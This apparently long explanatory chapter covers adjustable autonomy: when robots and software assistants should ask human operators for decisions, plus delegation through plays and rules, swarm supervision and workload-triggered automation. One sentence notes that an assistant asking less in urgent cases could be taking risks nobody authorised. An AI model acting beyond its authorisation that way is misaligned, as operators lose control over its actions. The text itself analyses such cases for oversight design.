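Suppose an inspection robot finds a puddle in a corridor and asks the operator whether to drive through it. The operator's answer is worth 10 points, and the robot's own judgement is worth 6. Replies take an average of 60 seconds, and the chance of a reply in the next second stays the same however long the robot has waited. Each second of waiting therefore gives a 1-in-60 chance of gaining 4 points, an average gain of 4/60 = 0.067 points. The robot should wait as long as each second of delay takes away less than 0.067 points, and act on its own judgement once it takes away more.

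The best choice depends on how the penalty for delay changes over time. In the last row of this table, the penalty starts at zero and rises by 0.001 points per second every second, so it passes 0.067 points per second after 67 seconds.

| Cost of each second of delay | Act at once | Wait until an answer comes | Wait up to 67 seconds, then act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| 0.10 points | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
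| Rising from zero | 6.0 | 6.4 | 7.6 |

A time limit on waiting doesn't help if each second of delay does the same harm. If waiting was right at the start, it is still right ten minutes later, because the next second does the same harm and has the same chance of bringing an answer. Scerri and colleagues prove a more general version of this, which applies only if the chance of a reply stays constant and the harm from delay does not accelerate.

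In practice, silence often suggests that no answer is coming. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the request never reached the operator. After 66 seconds without a reply, that chance has risen to 25 per cent, and the gain from waiting another second has fallen from 0.067 points to 0.05. If every second of delay loses 0.05 points, the robot should stop waiting then.

The right time limit also depends on how good the machine's own decision is. If the robot's judgement about the puddle were worth only 1 point, waiting would gain 9/60 = 0.15 points per second. With the rising penalty for waiting, the robot should wait 150 seconds instead of 67. The assistants' five-minute limit was the same for cancelling a meeting as for postponing it.

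Gaining time can be better than either waiting or acting. Suppose the robot can photograph another gauge while it waits, which sets the growing penalty for delay back by 60 seconds. After 67 seconds without a reply, this is worth about 1.3 points, so the robot should do it if the detour loses fewer points than that. Scerri and colleagues found, in an example where the penalty rises exponentially, that gaining time is most valuable when the chance of a reply is neither very high nor very low. Extra time adds little when the operator is about to answer anyway and is wasted when an answer is unlikely.

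For the office assistants, Scerri and colleagues estimated that users took an average of five minutes to reply at their desks and an hour on a handheld device. The scores for four situations show why no single sequence was enough:

| Situation | Decide alone | Ask, then decide alone | Ask, postpone, then decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
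| Large meeting, user in the office | 14.6 | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The users were active participants in the small meetings and passive ones in the large meetings. Asking and waiting indefinitely scored far below zero in all four situations, because the penalty for waiting rose exponentially in the model. When the user was away and the meeting was large, asking was no better than deciding alone.

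### Seven months of daily use

The assistants chose their sequences with a Markov decision process. This model lists the possible situations and actions, and the probability that each action leads to each new situation. A standard algorithm then works out the best action for every situation. The model for one meeting had 2,800 situations, defined by factors such as the user's location, the time relative to the meeting and any reply so far. It penalized postponements more heavily as they accumulated and effectively ruled out a fourth.

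Ten people used the assistants from June to December 2000, and the software monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed or cancelled, and the assistants usually made at least half of the delays by themselves. None of the four serious failures happened again. The remaining mistakes were mostly requests that came a few minutes earlier than necessary.

This evidence from real work is encouraging, but Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe were among the users, and no comparison group used a simpler rule. Some users started to arrive a minute or two early so that their assistant would not report them late and postpone the meeting. Others felt they had less privacy because the assistants tracked their location and published it on a web page. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) includes privacy and social norms among the project's lessons.

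A simple rule did work for one recurring decision. When the group needed a speaker, assistants submitted offers for their users, and the software had to decide when to close the list. Conditions varied little from meeting to meeting, so the developers tried replacing the full model with three lines of code that left the decision with a person for a time and then made it automatically. On the logs of three selections, the full model closed the list with 25, 14 and 29 per cent of the time remaining, and the short version with 26, 20 and 23 per cent.

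Longer sequences of control transfers are useful mainly when delay does moderate harm. Scerri and colleagues simulated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers and found that the best sequence transferred control more than once in 70 per cent of cases. When delay did little harm, it was usually best to leave the decision with the most capable person. When the harm grew quickly, it was usually best to give that person a short time to answer and then let the machine decide.

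When Scerri and colleagues raised the penalty for keeping coworkers waiting, the number of times the assistants planned to ask their users for help first rose and then fell. An assistant could decide alone when the penalty was low because a mistake did little harm. It also asked less once the penalty was so high that waiting for its user would do too much harm. A machine that asks less often in urgent situations may therefore be following a sound plan, though it could also be taking risks nobody has authorised.

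### When the operator's answer may be worse

The puddle example assumes that the operator's answer is better than the robot's and stays that way. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) questions this assumption for time-critical work. An operator may understand the whole incident but lack accurate, up-to-date information about a particular machine's situation. In earlier disaster simulations, human advice sometimes made the team perform worse. Schurr and colleagues conclude that a team of machines cannot blindly accept or reject human input.

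An answer can also lose value while the robot waits for it. Suppose the puddle comes from a spreading leak, so the operator's answer is worth 10 points at first but loses 0.05 points every second. If the penalty for delay is 0.02 points per second, the robot should act alone after 56 seconds, when the operator's advantage has shrunk to 1.2 points. If the answer kept its full value, the robot should wait however long the operator took.

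Asking the operator is a mistake when the machine can answer the question better itself, even if the reply would come instantly. For example, a robot's tilt sensor may measure a slope better than the operator can judge it through a camera. The operator may still be the right person to decide whether the robot should be on that slope at all, since another crew may need the corridor.

### Requests based on uncertainty

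Some machines ask whenever they are unsure. Scerri and colleagues cite Gunderson and Martin, whose approach used uncertainty as the only reason to give a decision to the user. This avoids the need to estimate reply times and costs, but it can produce the wrong requests. The uncertainty has to be weighed against the possible harm:

ask if (1 − confidence) × cost of a mistake > cost of asking

Suppose a request takes 30 seconds and the operator's answer is always correct. A robot estimates an 80 per cent chance that a photograph is sharp enough, and a mistake would mean a 100-second return trip. The expected loss from not asking is 20 seconds, so it should not ask. Another robot estimates a 95 per cent chance that it can get through a gap, but if it gets stuck, staff will need an hour to free it. The expected loss is 180 seconds, so this robot should ask, despite its higher confidence. A rule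 that robots ask whenever their confidence is below 90 per cent would get both decisions wrong.

The calculation also depends on whether the robot's confidence is accurate. If a robot is wrong in a fifth of the cases where it reports 95 per cent confidence, the expected loss at the gap is 720 seconds, four times the estimate. Designers can check this by comparing the reported confidence with the share of decisions that were right.

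The same reasoning applies to the permission prompts of a programming agent such as Claude Code. Suppose users refuse one prompt in 20 and each prompt takes them 10 seconds. They then spend 200 seconds on prompts for every action they refuse. Asking every time would be worthwhile only if the average refused action would have done more harm than the loss of those 200 seconds. One deleted database could easily do more harm than the time lost to approving thousands of harmless commands, which is a reason to keep asking about deletions and to ask less about actions that are easy to reverse. The calculation also assumes that users refuse the right commands, which is less likely if they approve prompts carelessly.

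### Learning from past requests

Counting past successes, as Sellner and colleagues did, keeps the estimates close to what the robot has achieved. But the counts depend only on the number of earlier failures, so they don't distinguish a clean gauge from a dirty one. A learned model can use more information about the situation, as the assistants' decision trees did with their dozen facts, but it needs many more examples, and the trees had too few. Scerri and colleagues think the trees might eventually have learned to balance the tradeoffs, but only with a very large amount of training data.

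Either method can also leave a machine with an outdated estimate. In the gauge example, a robot that always asks for help after one failure never makes a second attempt by itself, so its estimated chance of success on that attempt stays at 40 per cent even if a software update has raised the real chance to 80. The plant could have the robot retry occasionally when the operator is busy and a mistake would do no harm, or test its second attempts after each update.

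Users can correct some of a machine's estimates directly. The office assistants let them forbid certain actions in certain situations, or require the assistant to ask. Some users forbade their assistants to move meetings to lunchtime. Users who knew they would always answer when in their office could have the assistant leave the decision to them there. Ten constraints, combined from all the users, let the software rule out 1,180 of 2,760 situations in one version of the meeting model, but it still had to plan what to do in the rest.

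### When an approval is required

Acting alone after a time limit is not acceptable when the rules require a person's approval. It would turn the approval into a veto, which is the difference between steps 5 and 6 on Sheridan's scale. The robot needs something else to do if no answer comes, and this must not itself need a new approval. For the inspection robots, the designer might plan the following:

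| Request | While the robot waits | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|
| Check an unclear gauge reading | Photograph the next gauge | Mark the reading as unconfirmed and continue |
| Choose a way round a blocked corridor | Stop where it does not block the lift | Take the longer mapped route |
| Permit entry to an unmapped room | Finish other work on that floor | Leave the room out and list it in the report |
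| Permit the opening of a valve | Stay clear of the valve | Ask the deputy supervisor, if the permit rules allow it, and otherwise leave the valve shut |

The robot may take the longer mapped route without asking, because the operator approved such routes only out of habit. It must leave the valve shut while it waits for the shift supervisor's reply, however long that takes. Asking a deputy as well makes an answer more likely and still leaves the decision to a person.

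A fallback can still fail if the robot has already put itself in a bad position. Suppose it drives into a narrow passage where it may neither continue nor reverse without approval, and then loses the radio link. To avoid such traps, the assistants' planning software forbids any action that could lead to a situation where the users' constraints forbid every action. A robot following this rule would stay out of the passage unless it already had permission to reverse.

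The robots should record when they asked for help, when an answer came and what they did without one. Time limits for waiting that are based on replies from a quiet day shift would be too short for a night shift with one operator, and the robots would skip rooms that the operator could have let them enter a minute later.

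## Delegating by goals and rules, and letting machines reassign work

An operator can give a machine a plan, a set of rules or a goal with limits, so that one decision covers many later actions and the operator does not have to approve each step. People still decide what the machine may do, but less often.

### Calling a play

In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller compares this kind of instruction to a sports team's playbook. A coach calls a play by name, and the players, who have all learned it, work out the details. In Miller's Playbook software, the operator and an automated planner share a model that divides each play into smaller tasks. The operator can give only the play's name or specify as many details as they like.

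One prototype planned missions for uncrewed combat aircraft. To stop an enemy from using an airfield, the operator would proceed as follows:

1. Choose "Airfield Denial" from a list of three plays.
2. Mark the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, usually on a map.
3. Add any further requirements, such as particular aircraft, an approach in formation or fixed points along the route.
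4. Press "Finish Plan". The planner fills in the rest of the approach, attack and departure, or reports that it cannot, for example because the target is beyond the aircraft's fuel range.

In Miller's design, a separate program passes the finished plan to the aircraft's control software and makes small adjustments during the flight. The prototype only planned missions in advance, and Miller's group was still extending it to aircraft already in the air. An operator could produce a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections.

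A play can also set a different degree of authority for each step. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) describes seven degrees, from full authority with no duty to report down to no authority. In a play called "Overfly", a drone takes off, flies to a target and photographs it. The operator might require the machine to get approval for the take-off, give it full authority over the flight, and let it only make recommendations about the photograph. Authority over equipment is set separately, so the software might use the company's own drone freely but need permission to take one from the battalion.

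Being able to make five selections quickly doesn't show that the whole job is less demanding, and Miller's prototypes had not yet been rigorously tested with people. In *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005), Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues had people supervise up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag, using plays, point-by-point control or both. The paper's main claim is about performance, but workload also varied with the interface. A computer simulation of the task closely reproduced these differences in workload, so designers may be able to estimate them before a trial.

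Miller and Parasuraman, in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, argue that delegation can make workload more balanced, though not necessarily lower. An operator can specify a route in detail when there is time, or call the play by name in an emergency and leave the route to the planner.

### Standing rules

Unlike a play, which covers one job, a standing rule applies to every job until someone changes it. Miller's example is a rule that a person must approve the release of weapons, whichever play is under way. KAoS, a policy system by Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues, has authorisations, which permit or forbid an action, and obligations, which require an action or waive the requirement. The permission settings of AI coding agents are similar rules.

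Miller's own policy system allocated network capacity on a battlefield. Commanders set rules in advance that gave each kind of request a value, and the software gave priority to the requests with the highest values. Because rules could overlap, the software checked them in order, usually from the most specific to the most general, and applied the first that matched. One rule might give a value of 0.8 to weather data for a particular reconnaissance task, the next 0.2 to any other weather data, and the last 0.1 to everything else. If nobody had thought to include a rule for medical emergencies, a request for an ambulance helicopter would get 0.1 and rank below a routine weather report.

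Rules from several people can also combine in ways that none of them expects. In Miller's system, each level of command could replace the value set by the level below or average it with its own. In one example, the immediate commander gave a request a value of 0.9, but its final value was 0.6.

A rule set for the inspection robots at the chemical plant might look like this, with the robot again applying the first rule that matches:

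| Order | Situation | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person is within two metres | The robot must stop |
| 2 | The task involves opening or closing a valve | It must ask the shift supervisor |
| 3 | The route enters an unmapped room | It must ask the operator |
| 4 | The robot is driving or taking photographs in a mapped area | It may go ahead |
| 5 | Anything else | It must ask the operator |

The last rule, to ask about anything else, helps only when no earlier rule applies. If a ladder has fallen across a corridor, the robot asks before moving it, because moving a ladder is neither driving nor photography. But if a pipe is leaking flammable vapour into a mapped corridor, the robot drives in without asking, because it has permission to drive in mapped areas, even though its motor could ignite the vapour.

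The plant could add a rule about vapour, but only after someone had thought of the danger. A more general safeguard is to include in each permission the conditions under which people judged it safe. For example, the robot could be allowed to drive in mapped areas only while its gas, temperature and water readings are normal. It would then have to ask for permission if an unforeseen hazard changed any of those readings.

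### Setting limits and seeing the consequences

Rules written beforehand can't take account of what people learn during a job. In *Sliding Autonomy for UAV Path-Planning*, Lin and Goodrich (2015) therefore let a searcher change a drone's limits while planning a flight and see the effect immediately. The software works from a map of how likely a missing person is to be in each place. The searcher can mark where the next part of the flight must end, and uses a slider to choose how many of the drone's 60 minutes of flight time that part may take.

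The planner then draws the best path it can find within those limits. Suppose the searcher marks a distant hill and allows 20 minutes. If the path misses a likely area on the way, the searcher can move the slider and watch the path change. Once satisfied, the searcher approves the path and plans the other 40 minutes. The planner has more choice of route when the endpoint is nearer or the searcher allows more time.

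Lin and Goodrich had 26 students plan simulated flights to search for a person in two scenarios. The students steered with arrow keys, linked ready-made patterns such as spirals, or set limits for the planner. They also answered simple questions in a chat window as a secondary task. The path score is the total probability of finding the person along a path, as a percentage of the best participant's result.

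| Average | Arrow keys | Ready-made patterns | Limits and planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path score | 59.4% | 72.8% | 94.6% |
| NASA-TLX score | 61.5 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Chat questions missed | 52.9% | 56.7% | 55.0% |
| Time to answer a question | 10.4 s | 11.2 s | 10.9 s |

Setting limits produced much better paths than joining patterns, with about the same workload score. People found setting limits easier than steering, but their results on the secondary task didn't show that they had more attention to spare. Lin and Goodrich suggest that people were absorbed in comparing possible paths and were also trying to work out how the planner behaved.

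People also made more decisions than they needed to. Without any human input, the planner scored 96.1 per cent in the easier scenario and 78.3 per cent in the harder one. When Lin and Goodrich gave it a single endpoint and took the best of three tries, it scored 99.5 and 98.6 per cent. Most participants set more than one limit, but only two of the 26 beat the single-endpoint score in the easier scenario and only four did in the harder one.

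A slower and more thorough planner, with no human input, beat 19 of the 26 participants in the harder scenario. Lin and Goodrich acknowledge that better planning software may therefore matter more than letting people adjust its plans. However, participants worked only from the maps. In a real search, someone might find the missing person's jacket, and setting an endpoint there would give the planner information it would otherwise lack.

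Some participants set an endpoint in one area, but the planner sent the drone somewhere else for most of the flight because that path scored higher. They then used the slider to force the path they wanted. Although most participants thought the planner gave the best results, 69 per cent preferred the ready-made patterns, perhaps partly because only that method had an "undo" button.

### Giving instructions to a team

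An operator with several robots can deal with them one at a time or give instructions to the whole group. *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007) calls these the sequencing and playbook styles and reports four experiments with 80 people in total.

In the first, 16 people guided a simulated robot through a maze while doing arithmetic. They either drove it directly or gave it a series of points to follow. Giving it points freed them to concentrate on the arithmetic, but they took significantly longer to notice when the robot got stuck. A beep and a flashing icon removed the difference.

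In the second experiment, the three-robot trial described earlier, operators stationed robots in different areas of complex mazes. Goodrich and colleagues interpret this as a change from sequencing to a simple playbook style. The 23 participants had no special command for it. They made the change because the robots needed help too often for anyone to attend to them in turn. A designer could make this easier by providing a command that assigns each robot to an area.

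The third experiment tested such a team command, but only for moving the robots together. Eleven people each directed three simulated robots that had to catch three opponents. Catching an opponent required two robots to be close to it at the same time. People were occasionally interrupted by a game of Tetris, during which they could neither see nor control the robots. In the most autonomous version, people could send the whole team to a place, and the robots then searched for opponents and followed them automatically.

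When the team command was added to these automatic behaviours, the robots were near opponents less often while people were directing them, but much more often during the interruptions. People spent more time planning, and the plans kept working when nobody was watching. In another version, the robots stopped at the end of a team move, and very few people used the command. A team command therefore saves little attention if the machines have nothing useful to do afterwards.

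In the fourth experiment, 30 people planned routes for three robots that had to cross dangerous ground and arrive together or in a set order. One screen showed a map on which people could change each robot's path. The others showed possible arrival times, the risk to each robot, or both. People rated the map significantly harder to use on the NASA-TLX, and the plans they made with it exposed the robots to more risk. They were faster with the map only when some areas were forbidden.

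Goodrich and colleagues conclude that operators may do better adjusting timing and risk than adjusting each robot's path. They would still keep the map available, which makes sense when the operator knows something about the terrain that the planner does not. The workload ratings cover only the planning, so they don't show how hard the robots would be to supervise as they travel.

### One commander and about 100 robots

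Tests with three robots provide little evidence about very large groups. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied a field exercise that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran in November 2021. In a mock town at an army base, a group of drones and ground robots had to gather information, find a target and secure it. One commander at a time directed the group from a closed room, using a virtual reality headset that showed a model of the town.

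The commander loaded a plan prepared before the mission, started its phases one by one, and could assign further tasks, such as surveying a building. The software could choose suitable vehicles based on their equipment and position, and a drone with a low battery could automatically swap with another. Oregon State University, where Adams works, compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments.

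Fan-out is a poor guide to this kind of control because it assumes that the operator must attend to each robot separately. According to *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey of earlier research, workload can stay constant as robots are added if commands apply to groups instead of single robots.

The two commanders who took turns wore sensors for heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Every five seconds, an algorithm estimated their overall workload, and Adams and colleagues counted a score of 60 or more as overload. Scores reached that level in 3.2 per cent of 12,181 usable estimates, or about 32 minutes in nearly 17 hours. The commanders crossed the threshold often, but IEEE Spectrum describes the overloads as brief. Even a brief overload can do harm if a drone needs an urgent decision at that moment, and the overall percentage does not show when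 the overloads occurred.

The estimate also left out some of the demand. The headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used an average value for visual workload from a model of a different supervisory task. The estimate therefore could not show when the commander had too much to look at, although the whole job took place on a visual display. The noise meter failed for much of the exercise, and the researchers replaced the missing readings with random values based on the good ones. The commanders also rated their own workload about every ten minutes, and their averages were low in the first seven shifts with ratings, from 22 to 37 out of 100.

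Both commanders had helped develop the system and normally used it for several hours a week, so a newly trained operator might find the work much harder. The main shifts involved roughly 80 to 90 physical vehicles, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones. The two commanders worked together in the shift with the most physical vehicles, which had 140.

Other people changed batteries, watched for danger in the field and relayed radio messages. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), another account of the same DARPA programme, lists five roles for people working with a swarm, including an engineer who looked after the vehicles' condition. The study shows that one expert can command about 100 vehicles, but operating them still takes a team.

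### Letting machines reassign work

The software in the field exercise chose vehicles by their equipment and position. The layered adjustable autonomy of Mostafa and colleagues also takes account of each software agent's competence. It assesses an agent's autonomy in three phases: selecting a task, selecting the actions for that task, and carrying them out. An agent may be fit to act alone in one phase but not in another. An agent that is not competent can switch with a more competent one, while people keep overall control of the system.

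One robot at the plant might choose sensible gauges to inspect and plan a good route, but have a scratched lens that spoils its photographs. Reducing its authority to choose gauges would not help, because its weakness is in carrying out the task. Suppose it fails to read 40 gauges in 100 and sends the operator a request about each one, while another robot fails to read only 10. If the second robot takes over the gauges and the first takes over the second's temperature measurements, which need no camera, the operator gets 30 fewer requests. At two minutes each, this saves an hour, and no person has to decide on each swap.

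Mostafa and colleagues tested the model with drones in dance, surveillance and search scenarios. They conclude that separate, adjustable layers let people and agents act at convenient levels of autonomy, which reduces the human's workload. But the paper's abstract mentions no measure of workload and presents the reduction as a consequence of the design. The claim is best treated as an argument until someone compares operators' workload with and without the exchanges.

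Exchanges can also create work. An operator who does not know that two robots have changed places may look for a blocked robot in the wrong corridor, so the screen should show every exchange. Permissions should name both the task and the equipment it requires. For example, if the shift supervisor has allowed a robot with a sealed sampling arm to open a valve, the software must not pass the task to a robot without such an arm.

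### Reusable patterns for dividing the work

Designers have little guidance on how to combine plans, rules and automatic reassignment. *Human-Swarm Partnerships* (Steane, Oakes and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 55 articles on people working with groups of drones and found very little practical advice. One possible remedy is a team design pattern, a reusable template that records what people and machines each do, what they need in order to do it, and the known advantages and drawbacks.

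In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) developed such patterns for uncrewed naval boats. In one, the software proposed tasks and a person chose among them. In another, the person set goals and the software generated and carried out the tasks. Two naval experts tried both under increasing time pressure and had no clear overall preference, so the researchers designed a mixed pattern, which two more experts assessed.

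In the mixed pattern, the software gathers and interprets information by itself, then ranks possible actions and explains the ranking. It carries out routine manoeuvres alone, but needs human approval for safety-critical ones. The pattern's listed advantages include reduced workload, and its listed drawbacks include confusion over who is in control. Van Tuijn and colleagues gathered opinions from four experts, which are useful for finding faults in a design, but they did not measure workload.

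Designers should also check a pattern's details before reusing it. In the detailed version of this one, "human-approved execution" goes ahead after explicit approval or when a visible countdown runs out. The system therefore treats no response as approval, as with the time limits discussed earlier. A plant that copied the pattern for opening valves would have to remove the countdown.

### The work that delegation moves elsewhere

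One objection to all these methods is that they only move the work, since someone has to write the plays and rules before the job and someone has to step in when they fail. Miller concedes that delegation can cause more work than it saves, as it can with a poorly trained subordinate. The commanders in the DARPA exercise relied on plans that people had prepared and refined in a simulator beforehand, and the workload estimates covered only the missions.

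Whether delegation saves work overall depends on how often people reuse a plan and how often it fails. Suppose the plant's operator spends 20 minutes on approvals in each inspection round, and a play would make them unnecessary. Writing and testing the play takes three hours. If one round in five produces a problem that takes 30 minutes to sort out, the average saving is:

20 − 0.2 × 30 = 14 minutes per round

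After 13 rounds, the play has made up for the three hours spent on it. If two rounds in three produced such a problem, the average saving would be zero and those hours would be wasted. Delegation therefore suits work that recurs in much the same form, and a one-off inspection of a damaged building may not justify a new play.

Moving work from the mission to planning beforehand can be worthwhile even when the total stays the same, because time spent on approvals during a mission keeps a robot waiting. Someone other than the operator can also do the planning, but the operator then has to learn what the plan allows, or they won't recognise when it has gone wrong.

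Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that an operator who had to be aware of everything the machines do would save no mental effort by delegating, and that the operator's instructions should determine what the machines report. A robot following its approved route on time need not report every turn, but it should report when it has left the route, will finish late or can no longer meet one of the operator's limits.

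Exceptions are harder to manage than planning, because nobody can schedule them and one cause can affect many machines. If the plant's radio network fails for a minute and all five robots stop, they may all need the operator when the network returns. At two minutes each, the last robot waits eight minutes. The earlier queue calculation doesn't cover this case, because it is only valid if robots need help independently. The rules could let robots in mapped corridors resume on their own once the network is back, so the operator could first help any robot that had stopped in an unmapped room.

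## Adjusting autonomy to the operator's measured workload

A play or standing rule works the same way whether the operator is idle or has five stopped robots to restart. Under adaptive automation, the machine takes over more work when the operator appears overloaded and hands it back when the load falls. Under adaptable automation, the operator decides when to make these changes.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) draws the same distinction, though its definition of adaptive automation also covers changes based on time or on the person's performance. The machine initiates changes in adaptive automation, and the human initiates them in adaptable automation. Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction*, found that the 14 studies they reviewed used the terms inconsistently.

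The main argument for adaptive automation is that an overloaded operator may have no attention left for delegating. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, point out that adaptable automation gives an extra task to pilots who may already have too much to do. Handing work back to operators also matters, because those with little to do become bored and lose practice.

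### The control loop

An adaptive system needs a signal, a classifier that turns the signal into an estimate of workload, a threshold, an action, and a rule for returning the work. Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, built the whole loop for 12 trainee air traffic controllers on a simulator in Toulouse:

1. Nine electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity, or EEG. The software used two rhythms, theta and alpha, because theta tends to strengthen and alpha to weaken as a task gets harder.
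2. Each person first handled three minutes of easy traffic and three of hard traffic, and the classifier learned which features of that person's EEG separated the two. During the experiment, it analysed two seconds of signal at a time and averaged the results over 30 seconds.
3. The software set a threshold for each person that balanced false alarms against missed overloads.
4. Above the threshold, the radar display hid irrelevant aircraft and non-critical alerts, highlighted the aircraft that was calling, and made collision warnings more conspicuous.
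5. When the average fell below the threshold, the display returned to normal.

This system changed what the controllers saw but left them all their decisions. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes stress that an adaptive system need not change who does a task. It can show less detail, or present information as sound instead of text. At the chemical plant, the software might hold back routine progress messages while the operator seems busy. This does little harm if the operator is not really overloaded.

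The return rule must account for the adjustment's own effect on workload. Suppose the plant keeps route approvals for quiet periods because they help the operator follow the robots' movements. The software drops them when the operator is busy more than 80 per cent of the time and restores them below 70 per cent. In the earlier calculation for five robots, the operator was busy 89 per cent of the time with approvals and 64 per cent without. The software would therefore keep dropping and restoring the approvals, even though the robots' need for help had not changed. To stop this cycle, the plant has to set the threshold for restoring approvals below 64 per cent.

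### Choosing a signal

The simplest trigger for adjusting the machine's autonomy is an event that usually brings a lot of work, such as a failure of the plant's radio network. The machine can react at once and needs no sensors on the operator. But the designer has to assume that the event will cause overload, an assumption that may be wrong for an experienced operator on a quiet day.

Performance is closer to the operator's actual state. The software can track how quickly the operator answers requests, or how many they miss. In a simulated mission with several air and ground vehicles, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser used a change-detection task, which tested whether people noticed changes on a complex display. But performance drops only after the operator has started to fall behind, and the drop can have causes other than workload. The switcher that Chiou and colleagues built measured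 the robot's progress, which also fell when an operator left the route on purpose.

A task model estimates workload from what the operator has to do. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, used one in a US Army experiment in 2025. They scored the workload of each of 192 combinations of subtasks in a flight-like simulation. The software could then display the workload over the past 10 seconds. It could also predict the workload 5 seconds ahead, because the scenario file listed the upcoming tasks. A real control room has no such file, but its software can count the waiting requests and look up how long each kind usually takes. A task model doesn't account for the operator's skill or fatigue, so a tired novice gets the same score as a rested expert.

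Physiological signals can in principle distinguish those two people. *Cardiovascular state changes in simulated work environments* notes that heart measures are fairly easy to record continuously, and *Neuroergonomics* reports that EEG could sample an operator's state up to about 30 times a second. Single samples are too noisy to act on, so the software has to average them, which causes a delay. If the raw index of Aricò and colleagues jumped from 0 to 1, its 30-second average would take about 14 seconds to pass their typical threshold of 0.48. Other signals may be slower. *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (2025) describes an experiment that held each workload level for five minutes to give physiological signals time to respond.

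Accuracy also depends heavily on who is wearing the sensors and what they are doing. *A Systematic Review of Ground-Truth Labeling and Prediction for Cognitive Workload Adaptive Systems* (Das, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) covered 75 studies. Classifiers averaged 85.6 per cent accuracy on people whose data they had trained on and 80.3 per cent on new people. These averages come from different sets of studies, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much accuracy drops with new people. Changing the task can reduce accuracy more. One classifier was 95 per cent accurate within a single level of difficulty, but only 54 per cent accurate on a different task.

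A classifier that scores highly may still not detect overload, because researchers have to check it against some other measure of workload. More than a quarter of the studies in the review used people's own ratings, usually given after the task. *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025) instead trained its classifiers to predict values from a task model, using data from devices including an eye tracker, a chest-worn monitor, motion trackers and a microphone. A classifier trained this way can score well by reproducing the model, including any mistakes. A plant that already has a good task model might gain little from adding the sensors.

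| Trigger | Delay | Main source of error | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | None | The event may not overload this operator | – |
| Performance | Until work slows or goes wrong | Performance may drop for another reason | – |
| Task model | None, if the upcoming work is known | Ignores skill and fatigue | – |
| Physiology | Seconds to minutes | Differences between people and tasks | 75% in Aricò and colleagues' calibration; 80% on average for new people in Das and colleagues' review |

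### False alarms

An accurate detector can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose software at the plant classifies the operator's state once a minute, and the operator is overloaded 10 per cent of the time. The detector has a sensitivity of 85 per cent, meaning that it flags 85 per cent of the overloaded minutes. Its specificity is also 85 per cent, so it correctly leaves 85 per cent of the other minutes alone. Over 1,000 minutes, the results would be:

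| | Overloaded | Not overloaded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 85 | 135 | 220 |
| No alarm | 15 | 765 | 780 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 85 of the 220 alarms, or 39 per cent, are right. The detector is 85 per cent accurate, but software that never raised an alarm would be 90 per cent accurate. If the operator were overloaded 30 per cent of the time, 71 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be right. Laboratory figures can therefore look better than results at work. Aricò and colleagues calibrated their classifier on equal amounts of easy and hard traffic. With that split, 85 per cent of this detector's alarms would be right.

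Acting on every reading would also make the system switch often. In an hour without overload, the detector would raise nine false alarms on average, and the machine would take over or hand back work about 15 times. Saghafian and colleagues report that too many adjustments disrupt the operator and harm performance.

The designer can have the machine change its level of autonomy only after two matching readings in a row. If the errors are independent, this reduces the changes from about 15 an hour to about two. But the machine then takes an average of 2.6 minutes to respond to a real overload, up from 1.2, and it misses any overload that lasts only one reading. The errors are also unlikely to be independent. If the operator's heart is beating fast because they have just climbed the stairs, the next reading will probably be wrong too.

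Another way to limit wrong switches is to have the operator confirm each one. Answering nine false prompts an hour, at 10 seconds each, would take 90 seconds. Requiring two readings would reduce the false prompts to about one an hour. A greater problem is that correct prompts appear when the operator is overloaded and may not notice them or have time to judge them. If the machine does nothing without an answer, the operator may get no help when it is most needed.

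### Experiments with people

Of the 75 studies that Das and colleagues reviewed, only seven had people work with a system that responded to their workload in real time. Most of the others proposed such a system after analysing recorded data.

Aricò and colleagues had each controller work through one 15-minute scenario with their adaptive radar display available and one with the adaptation off. The adaptation came on more often in hard traffic than in easy traffic, as intended, and controllers responded faster when it was available. Their NASA-TLX workload scores were also lower, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.068). The EEG index fell in hard traffic too, but this is weaker evidence because the same index controlled the display. No condition kept the simplified display on throughout, so the experiment does not show whether the timing of the changes mattered or only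 the display itself.

*Comparison brain based adaptive system and manual adaptable system invoking automation* describes a more direct test of whether software or the operator should control the switching. In one experiment, software used EEG to switch a tracking task between manual and automatic control. In another, people did the switching themselves. They reported a higher workload and did worse on a resource-management task, while people using the adaptive system were more aware of the gauges. These results favour automatic switching, but they come from two separate experiments, so other differences between the experiments could have contributed.

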